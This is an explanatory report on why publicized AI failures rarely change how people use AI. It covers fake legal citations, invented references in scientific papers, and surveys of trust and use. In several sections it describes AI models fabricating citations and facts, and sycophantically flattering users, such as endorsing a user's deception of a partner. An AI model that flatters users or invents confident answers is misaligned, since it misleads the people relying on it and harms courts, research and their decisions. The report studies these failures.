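# Why publicized AI failures fail to change user behaviour

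## From hearing about a failure to acting differently

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent text that is sometimes false. News coverage, court rulings, official alerts and word of mouth have made the models' main failure modes (recurring kinds of error) widely known, yet people keep submitting unchecked AI output to courts, journals and employers. Researchers in psychology, law and human–computer interaction study how people respond to these errors and whether knowing about a failure mode changes how anyone works.

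An Alabama appeal shows how little knowing about a failure can change what a person does. Two grandchildren had sued their uncle over a pair of family trusts, lost, and appealed to the state's Supreme Court. Their lawyer's opening brief cited several cases that do not exist and attributed quotations to real cases that do not contain them. The uncle's lawyers pointed this out in their response, citation by citation. In a single footnote in his reply, the grandchildren's lawyer admitted misquoting two law-journal articles, blamed his first use of an AI research tool, and promised that the "mistake will not recur." The next sentence ended with a string of citations, including two to authorities that do not exist, one of which the uncle's lawyers had already listed among the cases nobody could find.

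McCool (2026) wrote the court's opinion in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart* that April, nearly three years after a New York federal court had sanctioned lawyers for the same thing in *Mata v. Avianca*. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered the lawyer to pay $17,200 towards the uncle's fees and costs. It also doubled his court costs, referred him to the state bar and barred him from filing there again without a second lawyer's signature. A concurring justice found it hard to imagine how this could happen unless he had used AI "to craft the apology for having used AI". Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that at least one other lawyer was sanctioned that week for carrying on after a warning.

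An opponent had gone through the Alabama lawyer's own brief, which was a stronger warning than publicity. He may have doubted the new citations but not checked them, or he may never have doubted them. A remedy for the first problem would do little for the second.

### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

The invented cases are hallucinations, meaning plausible AI output that is false or made up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for his doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or year right.

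Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no such pattern predicts a person's birthday. If a birthday appears only once in the text, the model has very little to distinguish the true date from the 364 others. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should invent at least 20% of birthdays.

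Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. But most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A developer who tunes a model for such scores gets a model that guesses, much as students do in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

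AI models now differ widely in how much they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to get right. The lowest rate in autumn 2026 was 4%, for a version of Gemini 4; the next two were 11% and 14%. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 10% gives four wrong answers, and on the other 36 it declines or answers only in part. Someone who formed an opinion of "AI" from a 2023 news story may therefore be too harsh on one current tool and about right on another.

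Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is harder to spot because there may be no fact to look up. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

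Both failures are hard to notice because the answers are fluent. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally confident and coherent. One of the fake Alabama citations had a plausible name, a court, a year, and a volume and page that really exist. A reader would have to open the volume to discover that the page belongs to a custody dispute between a mother and a child's grandparents. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe users who mistake stylistic polish for reliability, and polish is most of what a user can see in a citation.

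Flattery from a model can be hard to recognize. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the university's account of the Cheng study, describes a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. In language like a counsellor's, the model's reply called this "unconventional" and found in it "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Participants in the study rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies as equally objective.

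Users' own satisfaction doesn't reveal errors either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran the same model under different instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, while the default version, which had no special instructions, scored 59.6%. About 400 people then used the versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. The final emails were of similar quality across versions, so users had little chance to learn the value of the added accuracy.

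### Seven steps

For publicity to change a user's behaviour, the user must hear of the failure, believe it, think it applies to the task at hand, doubt a particular answer, check that answer, find the error and then act on the finding.

A physiotherapist writing a leaflet on knee pain might ask a chatbot for three studies that support an exercise programme and get one that does not exist. She does not follow legal news, so she may never have heard of invented citations. If she has heard a radio item about a lawyer fined over them, she may blame his carelessness or an old version of the software. The second explanation is reasonable, since error rates differ so much between models. Even if she believes the problem persists, the item was about court cases, and she has to work out for herself that the same failure can affect citations of medical research. The Alabama lawyer drew just as narrow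 a lesson from his own mistake. His footnote conceded trouble with two journal articles, although the other side had also pointed out cases that did not exist.

To act on what she has heard, a user has to doubt the specific answer in front of her. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways that can happen: something in the response looks odd, or the user knows that this type of content (citations, figures, policy terms) tends to go wrong. A well-formed reference doesn't look odd, so she has to remember that references tend to go wrong, and people in the middle of a task seldom stop unprompted to ask whether what they are reading is true. Expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee that they will. *The Future of Truth* is a book about how AI is shaping public discourse, and its author almost certainly knew that AI makes such errors. Yet in May 2026 he acknowledged that the book contained more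 than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed, Scientific American reports.

A user who doubts an AI's answer still has to take the time to check it. Lawyers at the firm Butler Snow skipped this step. In *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), Bloomberg Law reports that a federal judge removed three of them from a case, and that the firm's "repeated internal warnings, controls, and policies" on AI counted against them. According to the Daily Journal, one partner had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The colleague who had drafted the motions signed them without checking either, and another partner reviewed one of the motions and left the citations in.

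Checking can also fail to catch an error. The physiotherapist might search for the title and settle for a real paper with a similar one, or confirm that a study exists without reading what it found. In the Alabama reply brief, the lawyer cited Ex parte James, a real case about public school funding, for a rule about trustees who enrich themselves. Asking the same chatbot again is an even weaker check, because it is not a second source and a sycophantic model may give whatever answer she seems to hope for.

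Even if she finds the fake reference, she can still delete it and keep the claim it supported. In the Alabama footnote, the lawyer did roughly this, admitting the misquotations but insisting that the principle behind them was "both correct and well-settled" and offering more citations to prove it.

Small losses compound along a chain of seven steps. If nine in ten of the people who reach each step get past it, about 48% (0.9⁷) end up acting differently. At eight in ten, the figure is 21%, and a campaign that made sure every user had heard of the failure, but changed no other step, would raise it only to 26%. The numbers are invented, and real steps will differ in difficulty, but the example illustrates why more publicity can achieve so little once most people have heard.

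People can also skip steps. An editor who looks up every reference out of habit doesn't have to doubt any of them first. Others reject an answer on a hunch without checking it, or doubt it and use it anyway.

### Relying less and relying well

We therefore need to distinguish several terms. Scepticism means recognising that a particular answer may be wrong and may need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, whether or not the check succeeds. Reliance means letting the answer affect what one decides or does. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behaviour, not an attitude. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

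Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment that shows why people's attitudes to AI are a poor guide to their behaviour. They gave 801 people AI-written replies to a personal dilemma and told some of them that a human was the author. People who believed they were reading AI trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower, but flattering replies swayed them just as much as they swayed people who believed the author was human.

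Cutting down on a tool is a different thing again from using it well. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and four users respond in four ways (the figures are again invented):

| What the user does | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Right answers forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Reads about a scandal and gives up the tool | 0 | 0 | 90 |
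| Halves use at random, checks nothing | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Checks the 20 riskiest answers and catches 8 errors | 90 | 2 | 0 |

The user who halves her use accepts half as many wrong answers, and a survey would count her as more cautious. But one in ten of the answers she accepts is still wrong, and she has lost 45 good ones. Whether she is better off depends on what she uses instead. Ibrahim and colleagues treat such underreliance, or disuse, as the opposite failure to overreliance, with its own harms. Likewise, rising use after a run of bad news does not prove that users ignored it, since they may have become choosier or the tool may have improved.

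### What can act on which step

Publicity mostly affects the first two steps. So does a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which indicates that errors are possible without specifying where. It can also lead to habituation, the weakening of a response to a warning seen repeatedly, because it looks the same beside good and bad answers. A targeted warning names the kind of task or content in which the tool tends to fail. With one, the physiotherapist would not have had to infer that a failure reported in court cases could also occur with medical studies. Teaching can also cover later steps, including how to check a reference and what counts as having checked it.

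Rules and penalties instead punish users for failing to verify, whatever those users believe. *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026) describes a requirement that lawyers and people representing themselves certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, or face sanctions. Courts also combine penalties with education. *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports a sanction that came with a compulsory course on AI hallucinations. The size of the penalty is in dispute. In the Butler Snow case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) called reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents".

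Warnings, lessons, rules and penalties are user-side measures, meaning they aim to change what users do. System-side measures change the model, the product or the surrounding process to prevent or catch errors. Examples are a model that gives no answer instead of guessing, a chatbot that draws its answers from verified documents, and a filing system that looks up every citation automatically. The second signature that the Alabama court demanded combines elements of both, because it punishes one lawyer and adds another reader before his filings reach the court. At Butler Snow, however, three lawyers worked on the motions and none of them looked up the citations.

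Different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of this question. Randomised experiments can establish that a warning or lesson changed behaviour, though usually within a single short task with little at stake. Surveys record what people have heard, what they believe and what they say they do, while adoption figures measure how much people use AI but not how well. Theory suggests why a step might fail, but its explanations need testing. Older research on warning labels and safety alerts tracks behaviour for years, but for products quite unlike a chatbot. Court records and corrected papers show that failures continue and sometimes, as in Alabama, that the person responsible had been warned. They cannot show how many others changed their behaviour, because a lawyer who began checking every citation after reading about Mata v. Avianca would not appear in them.

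## Court filings and scientific papers after the publicity

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to draft their response. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that they did not realise the chatbot could invent cases, and that nine of the cases they cited did not exist. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000, partly for failing to check the cases and partly for trying to hide where they came from. His line that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" gave the press something to quote, and Hicks (2026) repeats it in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Castel also meant the fine to deter other lawyers.

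The programmer Simon Willison blogged about the case at the time and suspected that the story would spread widely enough to keep lawyers and other professionals from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. He linked to a new list of court decisions, which has since become the best-known evidence that the publicity failed.

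### A list that grew, then slowed

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the list in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. He adds a decision when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that someone relied on material that AI had invented, usually fake citations. He leaves out bare allegations, apart from some judgement calls, and doesn't try to track fake citations that no court has discussed. A six-figure penalty and a mild warning each count as one entry. Most entries concern lawyers or people representing themselves, but the list also includes a California prosecutor and a judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

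Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. Fortune (2026) reported 1,459 in late May. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

In May 2026 Charlotin told Scientific American that the list had seemed to be growing exponentially the previous autumn, but that additions had since levelled off at "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter". In November Robert reported that cases had fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

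Part of that decline is probably an artefact of delay, because decisions can take months to reach Charlotin. In May he described quarters of 350 to 400 decisions, and by November the counts for those same quarters had grown well past 400. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the 10 October version of his list, which gained another 150 over the next six weeks. Charlotin had only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those additions came from earlier quarters. The third-quarter count will probably rise too, and could end up close to the second quarter's. The fourth quarter would need many more late additions to catch up, since 117 decisions in under eight weeks is a pace of about 200 a quarter.

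Charlotin thinks the decline is real and mostly credits better AI models and tools. Although many people cite his list as proof of an epidemic, he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Separate national counts show that the problem continued after the early headlines. Law360 Canada published a tally of 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, only seven of them from 2024. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. Comparing countries would be unwise because Charlotin's coverage is best in the United States, where court documents are easier to get.

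### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the American entries on the list involve people without a lawyer, although news stories about it tend to feature lawyers. Vaquill AI counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers in data it downloaded in October 2026. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn had found 160 and 114, respectively, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

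Lawyers have heard far more about the problem than people who represent themselves. They have had coverage of *Mata* in their trade press, a formal opinion from the American Bar Association in July 2024, judges' standing orders and compulsory courses. A tenant who asks a chatbot to help fight an eviction may have seen none of this, and has no professional licence to lose. If the publicity had made lawyers much more careful, their share of new cases should have shrunk. Lawyers made up about 42% of Pfefferkorn's total and about 39% of the cases added over the following year. This small difference gives little sign that three years of professional warnings made lawyers behave differently from other litigants, but the evidence is weak because AI use may have grown faster in one group than in the other.

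Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms involved were small. Half were solo practices, and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. She suggests that such lawyers have heavy caseloads and little support. But she also notes that most American law practices are small, so they would make up most of the list even if they were no more careless than large firms.

Only five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, although one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days. Being caught may therefore change a lawyer's habits even if reading about someone else's punishment does not. But most of the cases were less than a year old when the sample ended in October 2025, so many of the lawyers had had little time to offend again.

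### Why the sanctions have not deterred more lawyers

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets federal judges sanction lawyers who file papers without making a reasonable inquiry into the law. Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, reviewed the Rule 11 decisions on legal authorities invented by AI and concluded that the sanctions had failed as a deterrent.

His argument draws on deterrence theory, in which a penalty discourages people if its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it exceeds what they gain by breaking the rule. Courts have left both the size and the chance low or hard to predict. Some judges have declined to punish lawyers who unknowingly cited fake cases, while others treat even an honest mistake as a clear violation. The fines Rodriguez compiled ranged from $250 to $7,500 per lawyer. Meanwhile, AI saves a lawyer time on every brief,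 and checking its output uses up some of the time saved.

The procedure also gives lawyers a chance to avoid sanctions. A party seeking sanctions must normally first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the offending filing, so a lawyer whose opponent spots a fake case can often avoid them by withdrawing the filing. Judges can act on their own initiative, but the official notes to the rule advise them to do so sparingly. Rodriguez would remove the 21-day protection for hallucinated authorities and define a reasonable check of AI output. He would also let judges who act on their own initiative impose sanctions without proof of bad faith, and give them more freedom to compensate the people harmed.

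Charlotin's data support the claim that penalties are uneven. Of the 587 lawyer entries that Vaquill AI counted, 158 had a monetary figure and 116 had a professional sanction. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Some of these figures include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

Judges also base penalties partly on how lawyers behave after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had the lawyer accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This approach is sensible because courts need lawyers to correct the record quickly, but lawyers who follow these rulings could as easily learn to apologize promptly as to look up the cases they cite.

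Even a personal sanction sometimes has little effect. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation suit over election claims, the judge considered a further $5,000 penalty for repeated mis-citation and wrote that earlier warnings and sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact" (quoted in Reason's *AI in Court*).

Rodriguez's evidence that deterrence has failed is the weakest part of his case. He infers the failure from the growing number of decisions, but that number could also grow if many more lawyers used AI, even if each of them checked more carefully. His analysis explains why the sanctions might deter too few people, but it doesn't measure how many they deterred.

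### What the lawyers said

The lawyers in *Mata* said they hadn't known that ChatGPT could make things up, which was easy to believe in 2023. More strikingly, lawyers kept saying this in later cases. Pfefferkorn writes that in many of the cases up to October 2025, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools may produce inaccurate results. She concludes that some lawyers never read the news stories about fake citations and then become the subject of similar stories themselves.

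Other lawyers blamed their working conditions. Reporters at 404 Media collected explanations from 18 lawyers, which Pfefferkorn summarises as heavy caseloads, illness or caring duties that competed with work, and misplaced trust in co-counsel, junior colleagues or support staff. Hearing about another fake citation would do little to help a lawyer who already knew the risk and assumed a colleague had checked the citations.

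A third explanation is that some users think their tool is different from the ones in the news. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight court filings contained invented legal authorities. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the lawyer who used the AI said she believed it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked citations itself. By this account she was wrong, but her belief would have made stories about ChatGPT seem irrelevant to her.

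The publicity may even have encouraged such beliefs. Stories about *Mata* focused on ChatGPT, so a careful reader could reasonably respond by switching to a product built for lawyers. Yet researchers who tested leading legal research tools found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In Vaquill AI's count, courts identified the tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. About 57 of those involved ChatGPT or one of its underlying models, and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers.

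The people who gave these explanations all had a reason to distort the truth. A lawyer facing a judge is better off claiming ignorance or overwork than admitting that he noticed the problem and filed anyway. One Colorado lawyer discovered before a hearing that the cases he had cited were fake, said nothing to the court and then falsely blamed a legal intern. His lie came out in disciplinary proceedings, but other lawyers may have lied in similar ways without being caught.

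Ignorance can't explain *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in November 2026. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who led his own firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had put over 200 of its staff through training and had a policy on using AI. After learning that some of the quotations in his brief were invented, he filed a correction that only deleted the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. The judge didn't sanction the firm but made him pay $2,500 himself. He already had almost everything publicity could have given him, including knowledge of the specific error, but he still didn't reread the cases.

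### Invented references in scientific papers

Court decisions reveal only the errors that somebody caught. Researchers can search scientific papers more systematically, because with a large enough index they can look up every reference in every paper, whether or not anyone has complained.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a study published in *The Lancet*. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By early 2026 it was one in 277, roughly ten times the earlier rate. The Decoder reports that the rate of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold. It adds that they often appear in review articles, which doctors' organisations use when writing clinical guidelines. A fabricated reference in a review can therefore lend weight to a treatment recommendation.

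*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely, examining 111 million references in four repositories. arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities) hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. PubMed Central holds peer-reviewed journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues searched two large scholarly databases for the title of each reference and found 95.1% of them. A language model then helped them remove items that weren't academic references. After they cleaned up garbled titles and searched again, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they searched for those on Google Scholar. Some real works still failed to match because of odd formatting or because no major index covers them. Such failures existed before ChatGPT, and their rate stayed fairly stable until late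 2022, so the team counted only the rise above that earlier level as hallucinated references.

| Repository | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend held to the end of the year, the four repositories gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year after the *Mata* ruling. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause may have been a new generation of AI search and research assistants, which routinely produce citations. The researchers who adopted these assistants had already had about a year to hear about fake citations in court.

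The two audits show the same direction of change but very different levels. Papers in the PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means one invented reference for every seven papers. That is hard to reconcile with one affected paper in 277, even if some papers contain several invented references. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole rise in unmatched titles to AI without labelling individual references as fake, so any other cause of that rise, such as a change in what authors cite or in how well the indexes cover it, would inflate their figure. They still regard it as a lower bound because their matching was lenient and checked only titles, so an invented reference with a real title would have passed.

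Most affected papers had largely genuine reference lists, typically with one or two invented entries. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Authors could produce a largely genuine list by checking nothing, if the AI was mostly right, or by checking most entries and missing a few.

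Experts do make these mistakes, as the Delaware lawyer did, but in science they seem to make fewer. Data from the repositories support this, although Fortune concludes from cases like the lawyer's that experts are no less likely to be fooled. Zhao and colleagues compared authors whose papers contained hallucinated references with authors in the same field who published at the same time. On arXiv, the senior authors on affected papers had 62% fewer earlier publications, and on SSRN about half had none. Hallucination rates also fell sharply as teams grew. An experienced author is more likely to notice that a paper in their own field doesn't exist, and a bigger team has more people who might notice.

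Editors, reviewers and moderators had also heard the news, but they caught few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not set out to audit reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before publication, so that catching errors does not depend on a busy reviewer becoming suspicious.

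### How the count can triple while users improve

Suppose that the publicity had done roughly what Willison hoped, and that people who used AI to draft court papers had become twice as careful. The number of recorded cases could still have risen, because it depends on much more than care:

recorded cases = filings × share drafted with AI × chance of a fabrication × chance it goes unchecked × chance it reaches the record

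The table puts invented numbers into this formula.

| | Starting year | More AI use, more care | As before, but courts look harder | Better models, care slips back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a fabrication | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance it goes unchecked | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance it reaches the record | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
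| **Recorded cases** | **40** | **120** | **240** | **48** |

In the starting year, people draft 5,000 of the 100,000 filings with AI. Of those, 500 contain a fabrication, and 200 of these are filed unchecked. Judges or opponents spot 40, which reach the record. AI use then rises sixfold while the share of fabrications that go unchecked halves, so the recorded count triples to 120. If judges and opponents also become twice as good at spotting fakes, the count reaches 240, six times the original number, even though users are twice as careful as they were. In the last column, models fabricate much less often and users return to their old habits. The count falls from 120 to 48, which a newspaper might mistake for evidence that lawyers had become more careful.

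Of the five terms, the number of filings is the best known. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People representing themselves, the group that professional publicity is least likely to reach, accounted for about 11% of these cases for two decades and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. By mid-2025, their cases were generating 158% more docket entries (the motions, responses and orders on a case's official log) in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT.

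Estimates of how many court filings AI helped to write are much less reliable. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% of those from early 2026, and wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of people whose first language isn't English. Detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text. In one study cited there, paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

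*AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers then measured whether other complaints more closely resembled filings from Charlotin's list, which AI must have helped to write, or filings from before ChatGPT. By this more conservative measure, almost none of the Santa Clara complaints showed signs of AI drafting in 2022, but over a third did in 2026.

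The chance of a fabrication depends on the model and the question, and courts usually don't know which model a lawyer used.

Fabrications are almost certainly more likely to be caught and recorded than they used to be, partly because of publicity. A judge who has read about *Mata* knows what an invented citation looks like, and an opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find one. Charlotin's project also made cases easier to find and brought him referrals. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, the year he started collecting. Some of that increase may therefore have come from publicity helping people catch errors, even though it looks like evidence that publicity failed to change the behaviour of the people making them.

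A rough calculation suggests that growing AI use cannot explain the whole increase. US entries involving lawyers rose about ninetyfold, from 4 in 2023 to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of complaints that Shah and Levy's detector flagged rose eighteenfold, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Models have probably become less prone to fabricate, so the rest would have to come from more filings, better detection by courts or less checking by lawyers. The factor of five could easily be two or ten, because there were only four entries in 2023 and the complaints came from all kinds of litigants.

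Publicity is supposed to reduce the chance that a fabrication goes unchecked. Nobody has measured that chance, because court records don't show the fakes that lawyers catch before filing. Researchers also can't compare lawyers who heard the news with similar lawyers who didn't, because the story reached the whole profession at about the same time.

The scientific audits come closer to measuring user behaviour because they apply the same search to every paper and report a rate per reference. Their results therefore don't depend on the number of papers, and the chance of recording an invented reference stays roughly steady. The rate still depends on the share of references that AI supplies, the share of those that it invents, and the share of inventions that authors catch. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, AI models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied.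 At the lowest rate, if AI supplied one in ten of the references on SSRN and no author checked them, about 2% of all references would be invented, close to the 1.91% that the team estimated. If AI supplied half of the references, the same estimate would mean that authors had caught about four in every five inventions.

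## Surveys and adoption studies: people know about errors and use AI anyway

Court records and reference audits show how many mistakes got through, but not what people knew when they made them. Polls of the public since 2023 have found widespread doubt about AI's reliability alongside fast-growing use. These findings look less contradictory than commentators often claim once we separate the people who doubt AI from the people who use it.

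### How many know, how many have noticed and how many check

YouGov asked British adults who use AI to find facts how often they come across hallucinations. About 23% said very or fairly often, 33% said infrequently or rarely, and 17% said they had never noticed any. So more than half had noticed AI getting facts wrong and still used it to find them. Among people who look up facts with AI every day, 33% said they came across hallucinations often and 11% said they never did. Users can only report the errors they notice, so that 11% may include people who read the answers carelessly as well as people who ask easy questions.

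AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) has US figures going back to 2023. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 and asked how confident they were that information from AI is "reliable and factual". Only 9% were extremely or very confident, 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not very or not at all confident.

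The share of doubters used to be higher, at 61% in 2023, when the question named ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and 64% in 2024. Sampling error can't explain a drop of 15 points in two years, and the drop came while the list of fake citations in court was growing fastest. People may have become more confident because the models improved, or because more of them tried AI and liked it. Either way, public doubt did not grow over three years of stories about AI errors.

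A University of Melbourne team working with the accounting firm KPMG ran a much larger survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The fieldwork took place from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025).

According to their summary, two in three employees who use AI report relying on its output without evaluating it. That figure is less alarming given that the question asked how often people had done so at work, and the two-thirds include 24% who answered "rarely". Another 42% said sometimes or more often, and 34% said never. On a separate question, 56% said that they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it most of the time or always. Both results can be true because an employee can check most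 answers and still occasionally use one unchecked. Some of those lapses had consequences, since 56% also said they had made mistakes in their work due to AI (25% rarely, 31% sometimes or more often).

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) found a wider gap between what people believe and what they do. F-Secure sells security software, which people are more likely to buy if they are worried. In April 2026 it surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, most of them chatbot users. Among the users, 89.5% said that checking answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% checked regularly, while 34.6% checked sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never.

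The most common reasons for not checking were that people had no reliable source to check against (37.5%) and that the answer already seemed good enough (34.4%). Lack of time was much less common (19.2%). Another reminder that chatbots make mistakes would do little for the first group, who need a reliable source. Similarly, 42% of AP-NORC's respondents said it was difficult to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, while 20% said it was easy.

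### More users, and who the doubters are

Pollsters who have repeated their questions all find that AI use has grown. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on three polls from 2025, each of between 1,090 and 1,245 adults. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* compares Quinnipiac University's polls of Americans about AI from April 2025 and March 2026. Digital Content Next gives figures for Britain from Ofcom, the communications regulator.

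| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults who use ChatGPT | 34% (2025) | 44% (2026) |
| NORC | US adults who use AI daily in their personal lives | 15% (April 2025) | 21% (November 2025) |
| The Decoder | Americans who use AI for research | 37% (2025) | 51% (2026) |
| Digital Content Next | UK adults who use AI | 31% (2025) | 54% (2026) |
| AP-NORC | US adults who get information about the government from a chatbot at least weekly | 12% (2024) | 22% (2026) |

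Some of the rise in Pew's figure may come from a change in wording. Until 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, whereas the new question covered several chatbots. But use also rose in the other polls.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as a year earlier. The Decoder quotes Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, as saying that the "contradiction between use and trust of AI is striking". But "only some of the time" is a reasonable answer for a tool that is usually right and sometimes invents things, and someone who gives that answer and then checks the doubtful parts is relying on AI appropriately.

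Many people who distrust AI don't use it at all. In NORC's November poll, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provides, compared with 20% of people who never used it in their personal lives. Those never-users were 38% of adults, so the ones who distrusted AI's information made up about 30% of all adults, or three in five of those who distrusted it. About 20% of adults, or a third of all users, used AI despite having little or no trust in its information. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes a similar split across dozens of countries, with 44% of chatbot users trusting news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

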